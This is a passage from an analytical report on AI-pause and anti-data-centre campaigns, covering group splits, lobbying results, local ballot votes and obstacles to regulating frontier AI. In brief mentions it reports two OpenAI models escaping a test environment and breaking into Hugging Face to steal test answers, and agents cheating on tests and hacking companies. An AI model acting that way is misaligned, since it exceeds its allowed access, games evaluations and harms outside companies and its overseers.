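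Other supporters of a pause were divided. Some welcomed the break because they thought Elmore's personal criticism had driven away allies, including people who work on safety. Others thought it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence, since the public has to judge whether powerful people can be trusted. Several who disliked Elmore's manner still rejected PauseAI's stated reason for the break.

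PauseAI could disown the American leadership, but PauseAI US kept the name. The federation's licence gives it power over groups that got their name and resources from the centre, but much less power over an organisation that built its own following before the rules existed. PauseAI's website has listed Elmore among its national leaders. People who see an orange PauseAI banner on the news are unlikely to know which group is responsible, so either group can damage the other's reputation. PauseAI could avoid this by changing its name, but it would lose the recognition it has built since 2023.

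This quarrel arose because the leaders of the two organisations wanted different things, not because either organisation lacked someone entitled to speak for it. A clear hierarchy within an organisation cannot settle its disputes with another.

### Stop AI's split and expulsion

An earlier split was over breaking the law. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI says they did so because its leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Reichstadter had led PauseAI's mass mobilisation team, which helped people start local groups.

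PauseAI could refuse to let an action go ahead in its name. Nobody in Extinction Rebellion could do that before the Tube protest in 2019. PauseAI lost committed organisers when it refused, but the people who wanted to block doorways did so under another name.

In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. That September he was one of three people on hunger strike outside AI companies. Stop AI was also hostile to other people concerned about AI safety. One protester went on stage at an effective altruism conference and insulted the speaker and the audience. Another shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of catastrophic risks.

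By November 2025 Stop AI had an elected leader and shared funds. A dispute over the group's messaging and money then escalated. Stop AI alleged that Kirchner had assaulted another member and made statements "renouncing nonviolence". According to Transformer's summary of the group's statement, the other member had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Stop AI expelled him and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies that he might be a danger. On 21 November OpenAI reportedly locked down its San Francisco offices. The lockdown shows that OpenAI took the warning seriously, but it doesn't confirm every detail of the group's allegations.

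Stop AI could at least expel the member and issue a warning in its own name. At Occupy, where anyone could join the assembly, it would have been unclear who had the authority to do either. But expulsion also ended any influence other members had over him. The group could state that he no longer represented it, and had to rely on the police to deal with any danger he posed.

The incident also caused trouble for uninvolved groups. PauseAI US announced that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group's founding, and repeated its commitment to nonviolence and the law. Reporters had reason to ask about links between the groups, because PauseAI had organised a 2024 protest with the man Stop AI later expelled.

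A staff-led organisation dealt more easily with a smaller problem that year. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, hired the podcaster John Sherman as its director of public engagement, but soon parted ways with him after it came out that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks. It could act quickly because it was his employer. Sherman then set up his own organisation, so the wider movement had no more control over what he said than before.

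### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), the accused was a 20-year-old man, and the attack led reporters to question both PauseAI and Stop AI. Both groups condemned the attack.

The Austrian radical flank experiment suggested that such condemnations may protect moderate groups, but they can do so only if someone has the authority to issue them. PauseAI's leaders have made public dissociation a fixed rule, and they refuse to ally with anyone they expect to encourage violence.

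A group's rules and spokespeople cannot prevent an attack by one person. Groups that recruit through open chat servers and public meetings cannot know everyone who reads their warnings about human extinction, or how each reader will respond. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement may need a much broader base of supporters to achieve its goals. A broader base would probably make the typical supporter more moderate, but it would also include more people no organiser has met.

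### Assemblies, snowflakes and staff

Of these groups, the British group Pull the Plug is the most like Extinction Rebellion. Both want citizens' assemblies, made up of ordinary people chosen by lot, to settle policy. In its *About Us*, Pull the Plug calls on the government to fund assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions, and threatens to set up its own if ministers prefer to listen to industry. The group describes itself as a grassroots movement started by a few ordinary people. It has a small team with defined jobs. Members include a content lead who often speaks to journalists, a fundraiser, and a campaigner who works on a national demonstration.

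By asking for an assembly, Pull the Plug can bring together people worried about their jobs, data centres or the environment without first getting them to agree on one policy. Occupy's vagueness had the same advantage, but Pull the Plug has a demand that a minister could accept. An assembly might decide against a pause, which is a risk for anyone whose real aim is to get one. Ministers could also set a narrow question or ignore the answer, as happened with Climate Assembly UK.

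Humans in Control, an American group that Gates founded in January 2026, is staff-led but aims to build local teams. It uses a "snowflake" model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead their own teams. The group says it wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election and is concentrating on states that vote early in the presidential primaries. In August 2026 Gates handed the leadership to Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org who has much more organising experience. A leaderless group does not have to manage such a handover, but it also cannot appoint a more experienced leader.

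ControlAI, which began in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture, lobbies legislators and runs advertising campaigns rather than trying to build a protest movement. It has worked with protesters, for example on a London event that PauseAI announced its British chapter was hosting with ControlAI. But ControlAI has no local groups whose consent it needs before it backs a policy.

| Group | Who decides | Who speaks | Who can expel | Funding | Main tactics |
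|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Board and paid executives; chapters on most local matters | Communications director; national chapters for regional press | The centre, by revoking a chapter's licence | Grants and donations; chapters must increasingly raise their own | Legal protest, emails and meetings with politicians |
| PauseAI US | Its own leadership | Elmore | Its own leadership; PauseAI can only disown it | Donations | Legal protest, lobbying |
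| Stop AI | Members, with an elected leader by late 2025 | The group, through public statements | The group, as it did in 2025 | Donations | Blockades, hunger strikes |
| Pull the Plug | A small core team | Content lead and media staff | Unclear | Memberships, foundations and individual donors | Marches, university campaigns |
| Humans in Control | Executive director and staff | Staff; trained volunteers at local talks | Staff | Donations, but none from founders or top executives of frontier AI companies | Local teams, talks, questions to candidates |
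| ControlAI | Management | Staff | Management, as the employer | Donations | Briefings for legislators, advertising |

Unlike the occupiers of Gezi Park, most of these groups could each respond to a government's offer, but they could not give a joint response. A treaty might satisfy PauseAI, for example, while Pull the Plug objected that the public had no say in it. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion even among people with practical grievances, such as Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses and residents opposing a data centre. One interviewee thought the groups might find a common aim if they met regularly. The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that AI safety suits a broad coalition at all.

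### How many people turn up?

Only a handful of people attended PauseAI's first protest in May 2023. A year later the group coordinated protests in thirteen countries before an AI summit in Seoul, though the number of countries doesn't show how many people took part. In June 2025 it held what was then its largest protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office. About 60 volunteers from around the world came to its first training conference that month, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

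The largest protest for which PauseAI gives a figure was in London in February 2026, when about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI called it the largest AI safety protest until then. It organised the march with groups concerned about AI's present harms, so the total does not measure support for a pause. The organisers held an assembly afterwards where, according to da Rui and Fournes, people who had come because of present harms also ended up supporting a pause. This is encouraging for PauseAI, although people who stay for a discussion after a march are not typical even of the marchers.

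Pictures are a less reliable guide to the size of a protest than a count. Transformer noted that AI-generated coverage of a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office showed a dense crowd around a woman with a megaphone.

Far fewer people do regular work than turn out for a march. In a reply to readers in 2026, *One year of PauseAI UK* estimated that about 20 volunteers worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and that perhaps 100 would fairly reliably come to events. It gave the chapter about a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms the world. Growing from 20 to 10,000 would take about nine doublings.

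Until 2026 PauseAI could not track how many people took part in its campaigns. Its first count came from a tool that helps supporters email their representatives. In a campaign before an AI summit in India, twelve chapters used it to send thousands of emails across fourteen countries. Those emails may matter more than another hundred marchers, because PauseAI aims to show politicians that voters care.

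### Who can take in a sudden crowd?

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to the risk surged over the following days, and that calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies added to that attention. Time made the resignation a cover story, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026). The PauseAI volunteer whom Huck interviewed helped organise an emergency protest in response.

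PauseAI's leaders had been preparing for such an event. They use the writers Mark and Paul Engler's phrase "moment of the whirlwind" for a sudden surge of participation that makes political change briefly possible. They think only a movement that already has the capacity to respond can use such a surge. This one came about a month before their money was due to run out.

It is unclear how many people joined a group because of Coxon's resignation. In mid-2026 around 200 people a month applied to volunteer with PauseAI, and newcomers were already arriving faster than the federation as a whole could take them in, although some chapters had room.

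Part of the difficulty comes from how PauseAI usually onboards volunteers. A member of the onboarding team invites each new volunteer to a one-to-one call, then directs them to a local group or a team. If each call takes an hour including the follow-up, 200 applicants a month would take 200 hours, somewhat more than one full-time job. Ten times as many applicants would require about twelve full-time people, and PauseAI could not hire and train them in a week.

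Starting a new local group takes longer. In Germany, a full-time volunteer plans the first event with people in a city, travels there and helps them with leaflets and online publicity. The national chapter then tries to keep the group going if its leader leaves. This is good organising in Han's sense, but it cannot grow as fast as a viral post spreads.

The snowflake model spreads the work among more people. If one organiser trains five leaders and each new leader trains five more, the third round produces 125. But if only half of the people in each round stay and train others, the third round leaves about 16 active people. Humans in Control admits that it is too early to know whether its volunteers will stay and build teams without close help from staff. The group did give newcomers something specific to do, with talks on AI risk planned across the country for 14 November.

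An online pledge can take in almost any number of people at once because nobody has to interview them, but signing does not teach them to run a meeting. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks visitors to sign a statement calling for a global slowdown through international agreements. The online video creators promoting it claim more than 300 million subscribers between them. Signatories give a name, an email address and a location, and the Center for AI Safety has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

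A leaderless network could grow almost as quickly while asking people to do more. Occupy spread to other cities within weeks because its supporters didn't need permission. New PauseAI groups need approval before they can use its resources, which protects its message but slows its growth somewhat. The delay matters most just after an event like Coxon's resignation, when thousands of people may be willing to come to a first meeting nearby.

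## What have AI protesters and local campaigns won so far?

No country has enacted a pause on frontier AI, and the groups that want one have mostly won attention. State laws on frontier AI safety came from legislators working with small professional organisations. Decentralised campaigns have also won binding rules, but these restrict data centres, where companies train and run their models.

| Result | Position on the ladder in December 2026 | Evidence that a campaign caused it |
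|---|---|---|
| Google gave British government testers early access to Gemini 3 Pro | A voluntary promise kept | PauseAI's open letter came a few months earlier |
| 125 British lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement | Attention | Strong, since ControlAI's staff asked for the signatures |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; New York's takes effect in January 2027 | Strong for the staff-led groups behind the bills, weak for street protest |
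| New York State's pause on large data centres | In force, for up to a year | Advocacy groups and legislators had pressed for a broader one |
| Local limits on data centres | Enacted in many towns; developers are suing over some | Strong, since residents' petitions put many of them on the ballot |

### PauseAI's letter and its work in parliaments

PauseAI's most specific claim concerns Google, which signed voluntary safety commitments in 2024. In August 2025, 63 British politicians signed an open letter in which PauseAI accused Google DeepMind of failing to keep those commitments. Time, which broke the story, established that the company had not let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

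PauseAI UK points out this sequence, and the letter may well have helped, because Google has good reasons to stay on friendly terms with British politicians. But the only evidence for this is the timing, and a more capable model also gave Google more reason to want outside tests. Google kept its promise for this model but remains free to break it with a later one.

The letter had a clearer effect in Parliament. Several of the MPs who signed it spoke in a December 2025 debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed and helped to organise. The chapter sent a memo to every MP beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. The debate took place in Westminster Hall, where MPs can make a minister respond but cannot change the law. PauseAI UK has since proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill, under which the institute would be told about attacks that use AI in new ways. It has also begun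 campaigning for a law on AI developers' liability. Both measures are much smaller than a pause, but the chapter thinks that such measures are useful in themselves and make politicians take the group more seriously.

In February 2026, PauseAI held a conference in the European Parliament. Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, argued there that the Act's code of practice could cover models that companies use internally before release. This would matter to supporters of a pause because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company that built it. PauseAI hoped to work with Benifei on the change, but he cannot make it alone, and so far it is only a suggestion.

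Mass emails are the hardest of PauseAI's activities to assess. Its supporters sent thousands to their representatives before the AI summit in India, while ControlAI has helped people send over 195,000 messages asking US officials to support a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. These figures count messages sent, not what the recipients did next. PauseAI UK models this kind of pressure on the American sugar lobby. One politician who opposed the lobby recalled five weeks of phone calls from people who made pumps or boxes for the industry and said their jobs were at risk. But those callers had an immediate financial stake, which few people who write to officials about superintelligence have.

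### ControlAI's list of lawmakers

ControlAI began contacting British lawmakers in December 2024 with no contacts among them. About sixteen months later, a team of roughly three full-time advisers had obtained 125 signatures from lawmakers in several parties, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The signatories recognise a risk of extinction from AI, call superintelligence a threat to national and global security, and want binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The same analysis, which recommends further funding for the work, credits ControlAI with leading the push for two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment to a government bill in March 2026.

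ControlAI's reach is wider than its list of signatories. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). Its work also led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where its staff and people from other AI safety organisations testified.

The link between campaign and result is much clearer here than for any protest, because ControlAI's advisers met lawmakers and asked them to sign. The value of the signatures is less certain. Even if all 125 signatories were in the UK Parliament, they would make up less than a tenth of its members. They have also endorsed regulation in general terms, which is easier than voting for a particular bill that an AI company opposes. The US House's non-binding nuclear freeze resolution had the same weakness.

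ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, signed by its Canadian supporters, goes further and calls for an international agreement, with verification, to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Martin Champoux, an MP, signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs, though nobody could have signed on behalf of Occupy.

PauseAI UK is a much smaller organisation than ControlAI and collected about half as many politicians' names, but its letter only asked them to criticise one company. The comparison is therefore a poor test of whether volunteers or professionals lobby better. PauseAI UK's lobbying also depends on a few committed organisers, which makes this part of its work more like ControlAI's than like a street movement's.

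### Who won the Californian and New York laws?

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, and its successor, SB 53. In California an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and organising support. Three organisations with paid staff sponsored SB 53: Encode AI, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project. Encode started in 2020 as a grassroots student campaign against a Californian ballot measure on the use of algorithms in bail decisions, but by 2025 it was lobbying like any other advocacy group.

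After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier models. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener expanded SB 53 along those lines. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September. The sponsors had given up much of what they wanted in SB 1047, including legal liability for some catastrophic harms, in return for a bill that the governor's own advisers had more or less recommended.

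The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, made a similar trade. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after the sponsors agreed to bring it close to California's law. The deal removed that prohibition and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million.

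In both states, legislators had to decide which parts of a bill to give up, and they could deliver the votes for the weaker version. A leaderless movement could not have negotiated either compromise, although it could have supported either bill.

There is little sign that street protest helped pass either law. PauseAI's largest protest before the California Senate's final vote on SB 53 in September 2025 was in London, and its record-breaking march, also in London, took place after both governors had signed. Public concern about AI probably made both laws easier to pass, but legislators could learn about that concern from polls.

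### How local groups fought data centres

Residents have had more success with data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and water and can be noisy. In April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a measure giving voters the final say on certain tax-funded development districts worth over $10 million. Cities use these districts for data centres, among other projects. Great Lakes Neighbors United had gathered about 1,000 signatures for the proposal. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) called the measure the first of its kind.

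The number of similar groups that were active rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026). They were spread across 49 states. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in those three months. This roughly matched the total for all of 2025. Second-quarter figures were lower, at 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

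These totals are better evidence of resistance than of cancelled construction, because they combine abandoned projects with projects that will open a few months late. A developer may also drop a site because it cannot get enough electricity or money, and local opponents may get the credit. Attempts to show that protest stopped American nuclear reactors had the same problem.

State governments moved more slowly than towns. Maine's legislature voted in April to pause data centre construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, according to MultiState. New York's legislature approved a moratorium in June. Governor Kathy Hochul was running for re-election and had said the issue should be left to municipalities. On 14 July, she instead signed an executive order for a narrower pause. The order made New York the first state to halt new "hyperscale", or very large, data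 centres, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. Four were operating there, and developers had applied to build 39 more.

The order tells the state's environmental regulator to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for data centres of 50 megawatts or more, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. The pause lasts up to a year while officials study the effects and write permanent rules. Food & Water Watch, a staff-led group that had proposed a three-year pause, welcomed it as a start. In early December a stricter state bill was about to go to Hochul for her signature, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026). Until she signs it, the pause depends on an order that a governor could withdraw.

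### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November voters sided with opponents of data centres on 40 of 41 local measures, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Counts differ slightly because some measures covered industrial development in general. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and 77% of voters took the opponents' side, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026).

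Ohio held 21 of the votes. Places including Granville, Urbana and Piqua banned data centres outright, while others, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned any using more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Some of the other measures were much weaker. One in Wisconsin requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Several of the seven in Illinois were advisory questions, so the 40 victories produced fewer than 40 binding limits.

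The opponents are also less popular overall than the results suggest, because people collect signatures for a referendum where they expect to win, and a town that wants a data centre has no reason to vote on banning one. Still, opposition is clearly widespread. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction.

The many groups behind these votes were less isolated than they might appear. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots network, supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Many local groups also have recognisable leaders, but the opposition as a whole is leaderless in the sense that nobody could promise a developer that it would end.

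Opponents' only defeat that day was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people where a large data centre was already under construction. Michael Swartz, a software developer, and other residents had formed Voices of Harwood. Their measure, which proposed independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects, lost by 325 votes to 105. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, notes that the measure would not have affected the existing project, and the town's mayor denied that the vote was a simple referendum on data centres.

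A second defeat followed on 1 December in Clarksville, Arkansas. Residents had collected 425 signatures to force each of two referendums on bonds for a data centre, but voters approved up to $55 billion of borrowing, according to Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. Construction had started there as well. Later in December, Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, according to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*.

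### Why local permits suit leaderless campaigns

A developer needs permission to build, and a town council or its voters can refuse it. Opponents therefore only need to persuade their neighbours to use an existing power, whereas campaigners for an AI treaty need to persuade a government to create a new agency.

Leaderless groups are well suited to blocking things, and a local vote also fits that role because residents worried about electricity bills, noise or AI itself can all vote the same way. Each campaign is small, with a definite task and a deadline. If Voices of Harwood loses, campaigners in Ohio can carry on as planned.

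Ruddock reports that political committees aligned with the AI industry spent millions on the 2026 elections but gained little.

Local victories have begun to influence state politics. Lawmakers introduced almost 400 data-centre bills in the twelve months to August 2026, according to Bernard's *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026). Only about 11% of the bills in the 2026 sessions offered developers new or larger incentives, compared with 32% in Bernard's earlier review. After the November elections, nine governors or governors-elect had promised or imposed data-centre pauses, according to Data Center Working Group's *The Data Center Debate Coming to Your Statehouse*. Most of these pauses are still only promises, but no group campaigning for a pause on frontier AI has won anything comparable.

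### Why stopping a building does not regulate a model

A company that cannot build a data centre in one town can try another. Suppose each town has an 80% chance of refusing, and the towns decide independently. If the company needs one site and asks ten towns, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Opponents could therefore win an average of four out of five local campaigns and still usually fail to stop the data centre.

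Moving does delay a developer and cost it money, and a shortage of sites could slow the growth of computing power that AI companies depend on. So local bans might delay some future models, especially if whole states pass them too. But opponents have won least where the industry is largest. Virginia had 11,275 megawatts of data centres in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 657 in the market around New York City and New Jersey. Even modest reforms have repeatedly failed in Virginia's legislature, according to the Data Center Working Group.

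A ban on new data centres also doesn't restrict how companies use the ones they already have, so a developer can train a more dangerous model there without breaking any of the limits passed in November. The town has no power to inspect the model or demand safety tests. The 25-megawatt limit in several Ohio cities applies equally to a site that streams films.

Most opponents of data centres would not need a pause on AI to be satisfied. The US House has passed a bill that would make state regulators consider requiring data centres to pay for the electricity they use, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). A law like this could remove one of the main local complaints and allow more construction. PauseAI would then lose allies who had got what they wanted.

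### Who defends the rules?

The first serious test of a new local limit is in Trenton, Ohio, where about 80% of voters backed a charter amendment that bans data centres above 25 megawatts. The property company Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data centre there, and on 12 November it sued the city in federal court. Prologis argues that the amendment cannot apply to a project the city had approved and that was well under way. If Prologis wins on that point alone, the limit could still stop later projects. The city has to defend the amendment, although its officials had changed the zoning rules in 2025 to allow data centres.

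State governments can also overrule their towns. In June 2026 San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centres, and a state senator promised to challenge the ban (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*). Texas has already overruled Denton, where voters banned fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, in November 2014. The following May, the legislature took away cities' power to ban fracking, and Denton repealed its ban. Data-centre companies are now seeking state laws to speed up construction, according to the Data Center Working Group.

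Campaigners have looked for ways to make their victories last. Swartz's group in Harwood proposed a charter amendment because they considered it stronger than an ordinary local law. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved a data center ban that stays in force unless voters reverse it, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The next city council can't repeal the ban, but the state could still override it. To prevent that, groups from many towns would have to lobby the same legislature, and a network like Conserve Ohio would be more useful for this than separate petitions.

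Defenders of state AI laws have won one large victory. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. State attorneys general, governors, legislators and child-safety organisations had campaigned against the ban. Newsom had not yet signed SB 53, so they were protecting the states' freedom to regulate AI more than any particular frontier AI rule. They had to defend that freedom again in December, when Trump issued an executive order challenging state AI laws.

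The people who wrote the state laws still publicly defend them. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from lead lawmakers behind three of the laws, calls recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a "warning shot". Unlike protesters, these lawmakers can introduce amendments and testify against a federal override.

Other AI rules have weakened before they took effect. In August 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the state's law on algorithmic discrimination by five months, well before the Justice Department joined the lawsuit against it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying some of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. In both cases, the pressure for delay came while the law's details were still being settled, when companies had lawyers working on them and few members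 of the public were paying attention.

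## How does frontier AI differ from the targets of earlier movements?

Reactors, oil fields and GM crops take years to bring into use, and opponents can usually find out where they are. A frontier AI model takes months to train, and its developer can use it inside the company before the public knows it exists. Most differences like these make a leaderless campaign harder. But by late 2026 the heads of several AI companies were asking for limits, which reactor builders and seed companies never did.

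| Point | Frontier AI | Earlier targets | Effect on a leaderless campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | New models within months | Reactors took many years to license and build | Hinders lawmaking, though frequent shocks help recruitment |
| Number of targets | A few developers and chip factories | One company per reactor; many banks and farms | Helps a government enforce a rule; helps protesters less |
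| Rivalry between states | The US and China each fear falling behind | Weak for reactors, banks, oil and GM crops | Hinders |
| Technical detail | Definitions that date quickly | Similar for banks; simpler for reactors and oil licences | Hinders, except for small expert groups |
| Industry money | Very large | Also large, especially for banks and oil | Hinders |
| Public concern | Broad, but probably a low priority | Similar for the nuclear freeze | Helps with attention and local votes; hinders national law |

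### Speed and the number of targets

British abolitionists formed their committee in 1787 and won a ban on the slave trade in 1807, as Transformer notes, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more. AI changes much faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, observes that within four years models went from barely being able to program to writing most of the code at the big AI companies.

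Speed also makes it harder to delay a project with lawsuits, the way opponents of nuclear reactors did. A training run may be over before a judge hears the case.

On the other hand, alarming events come more often in frontier AI than they did in nuclear power. Seven years separated the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Less than two months later Coxon resigned from Anthropic. A leaderless network can respond quickly to such events if people already agree on what to do.

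The small number of targets should help with enforcement. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence. They need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines whose parts come from a handful of factories. Wiblin concludes that the US government could easily stop the race if this were its top priority. Protesters gain less from this concentration than a government would, because nobody can destroy the world's supply of advanced chips the way a few people could pull up a field of GM maize.

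### Rival states

A country could refuse GM crops or close its reactors without fearing that a rival would gain a military advantage. AI is closer to the missiles that the peace movement opposed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so a promise to stop is unreliable without inspections and penalties.

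If both governments came to believe that winning the race would also be a disaster for them, each would prefer to stop as long as the other did, and would mainly need proof that the other had stopped. Wiblin's hope for a treaty with China depends on this change of belief. Protesters can influence what their own government believes, but they have little access to China's.

### Rules that go out of date

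Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers proposals to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. Would the ban cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve the training software, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best result? Lorica admits to being cautious about new regulation, but a supporter of the ban would have to answer the same questions.

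Thresholds based on computation are clearer but become outdated. In October 2026 David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems, and Sacks predicted that this threshold would eventually cover many start-ups. If the cost of computation halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $1.25 million in ten years, and the law would cover companies it was never meant to regulate. If legislators raise the threshold too far, dangerous models trained by more efficient methods could fall below it.

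Someone therefore has to keep revising the number. A small group like Occupy the SEC could follow this work, which would be impossible at a mass meeting.

### Money and voters

Leading the Future, a network of political committees supporting candidates who favour the AI industry, started in August 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. By the spring of 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. Even the lower figure, which excludes AI companies' spending on lobbying, is more than 125 times what PauseAI operated on in its first three years. The industry's money did not prevent its losses in November's votes on data centres, but a campaign for a federal law would give the industry many more chances to influence legislators.

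Savers also have a stake in AI's growth. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a pause could hurt people who have never thought about AI. Blocking a new nuclear reactor threatened far fewer people's savings.

Concern about AI is widespread. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. That spring, Transformer cited an NBC News poll in which voters' net opinion of AI was lower than their net opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

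But these polls measure opinions of AI, not whether it would change how people vote. Wiblin argues that the issue is not yet extremely important to most of the people who are worried, though this is a judgement, not a poll result. Extinction may matter to them even less than other harms from AI, since it came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 Seismic poll. The nuclear freeze campaign had the same weakness.

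### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list from that day, in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day there were more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

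They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of slowing down later, with someone neutral to check that every company did so.

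*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) explains why employees can have more power than outside protesters. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so an employer that ignores them risks losing people it cannot easily replace. In April 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, an AI contract with the Pentagon, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. That August, news emerged that Google was developing a censored search engine for China. Two employees complained that fighting one project after another was unsustainable.

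Google could meet the Maven letter's demand on its own. The 2026 signatories instead asked the government to act, and their employers did not resist. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the statement was partly management's position. It is also unclear whether AI staff still have the power that Belfield described. By June 2026 Anthropic's models were writing more than 80% of its code, which might make each remaining engineer more valuable or easier to replace.

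### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek coordination with China. Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that with current models an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation but still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

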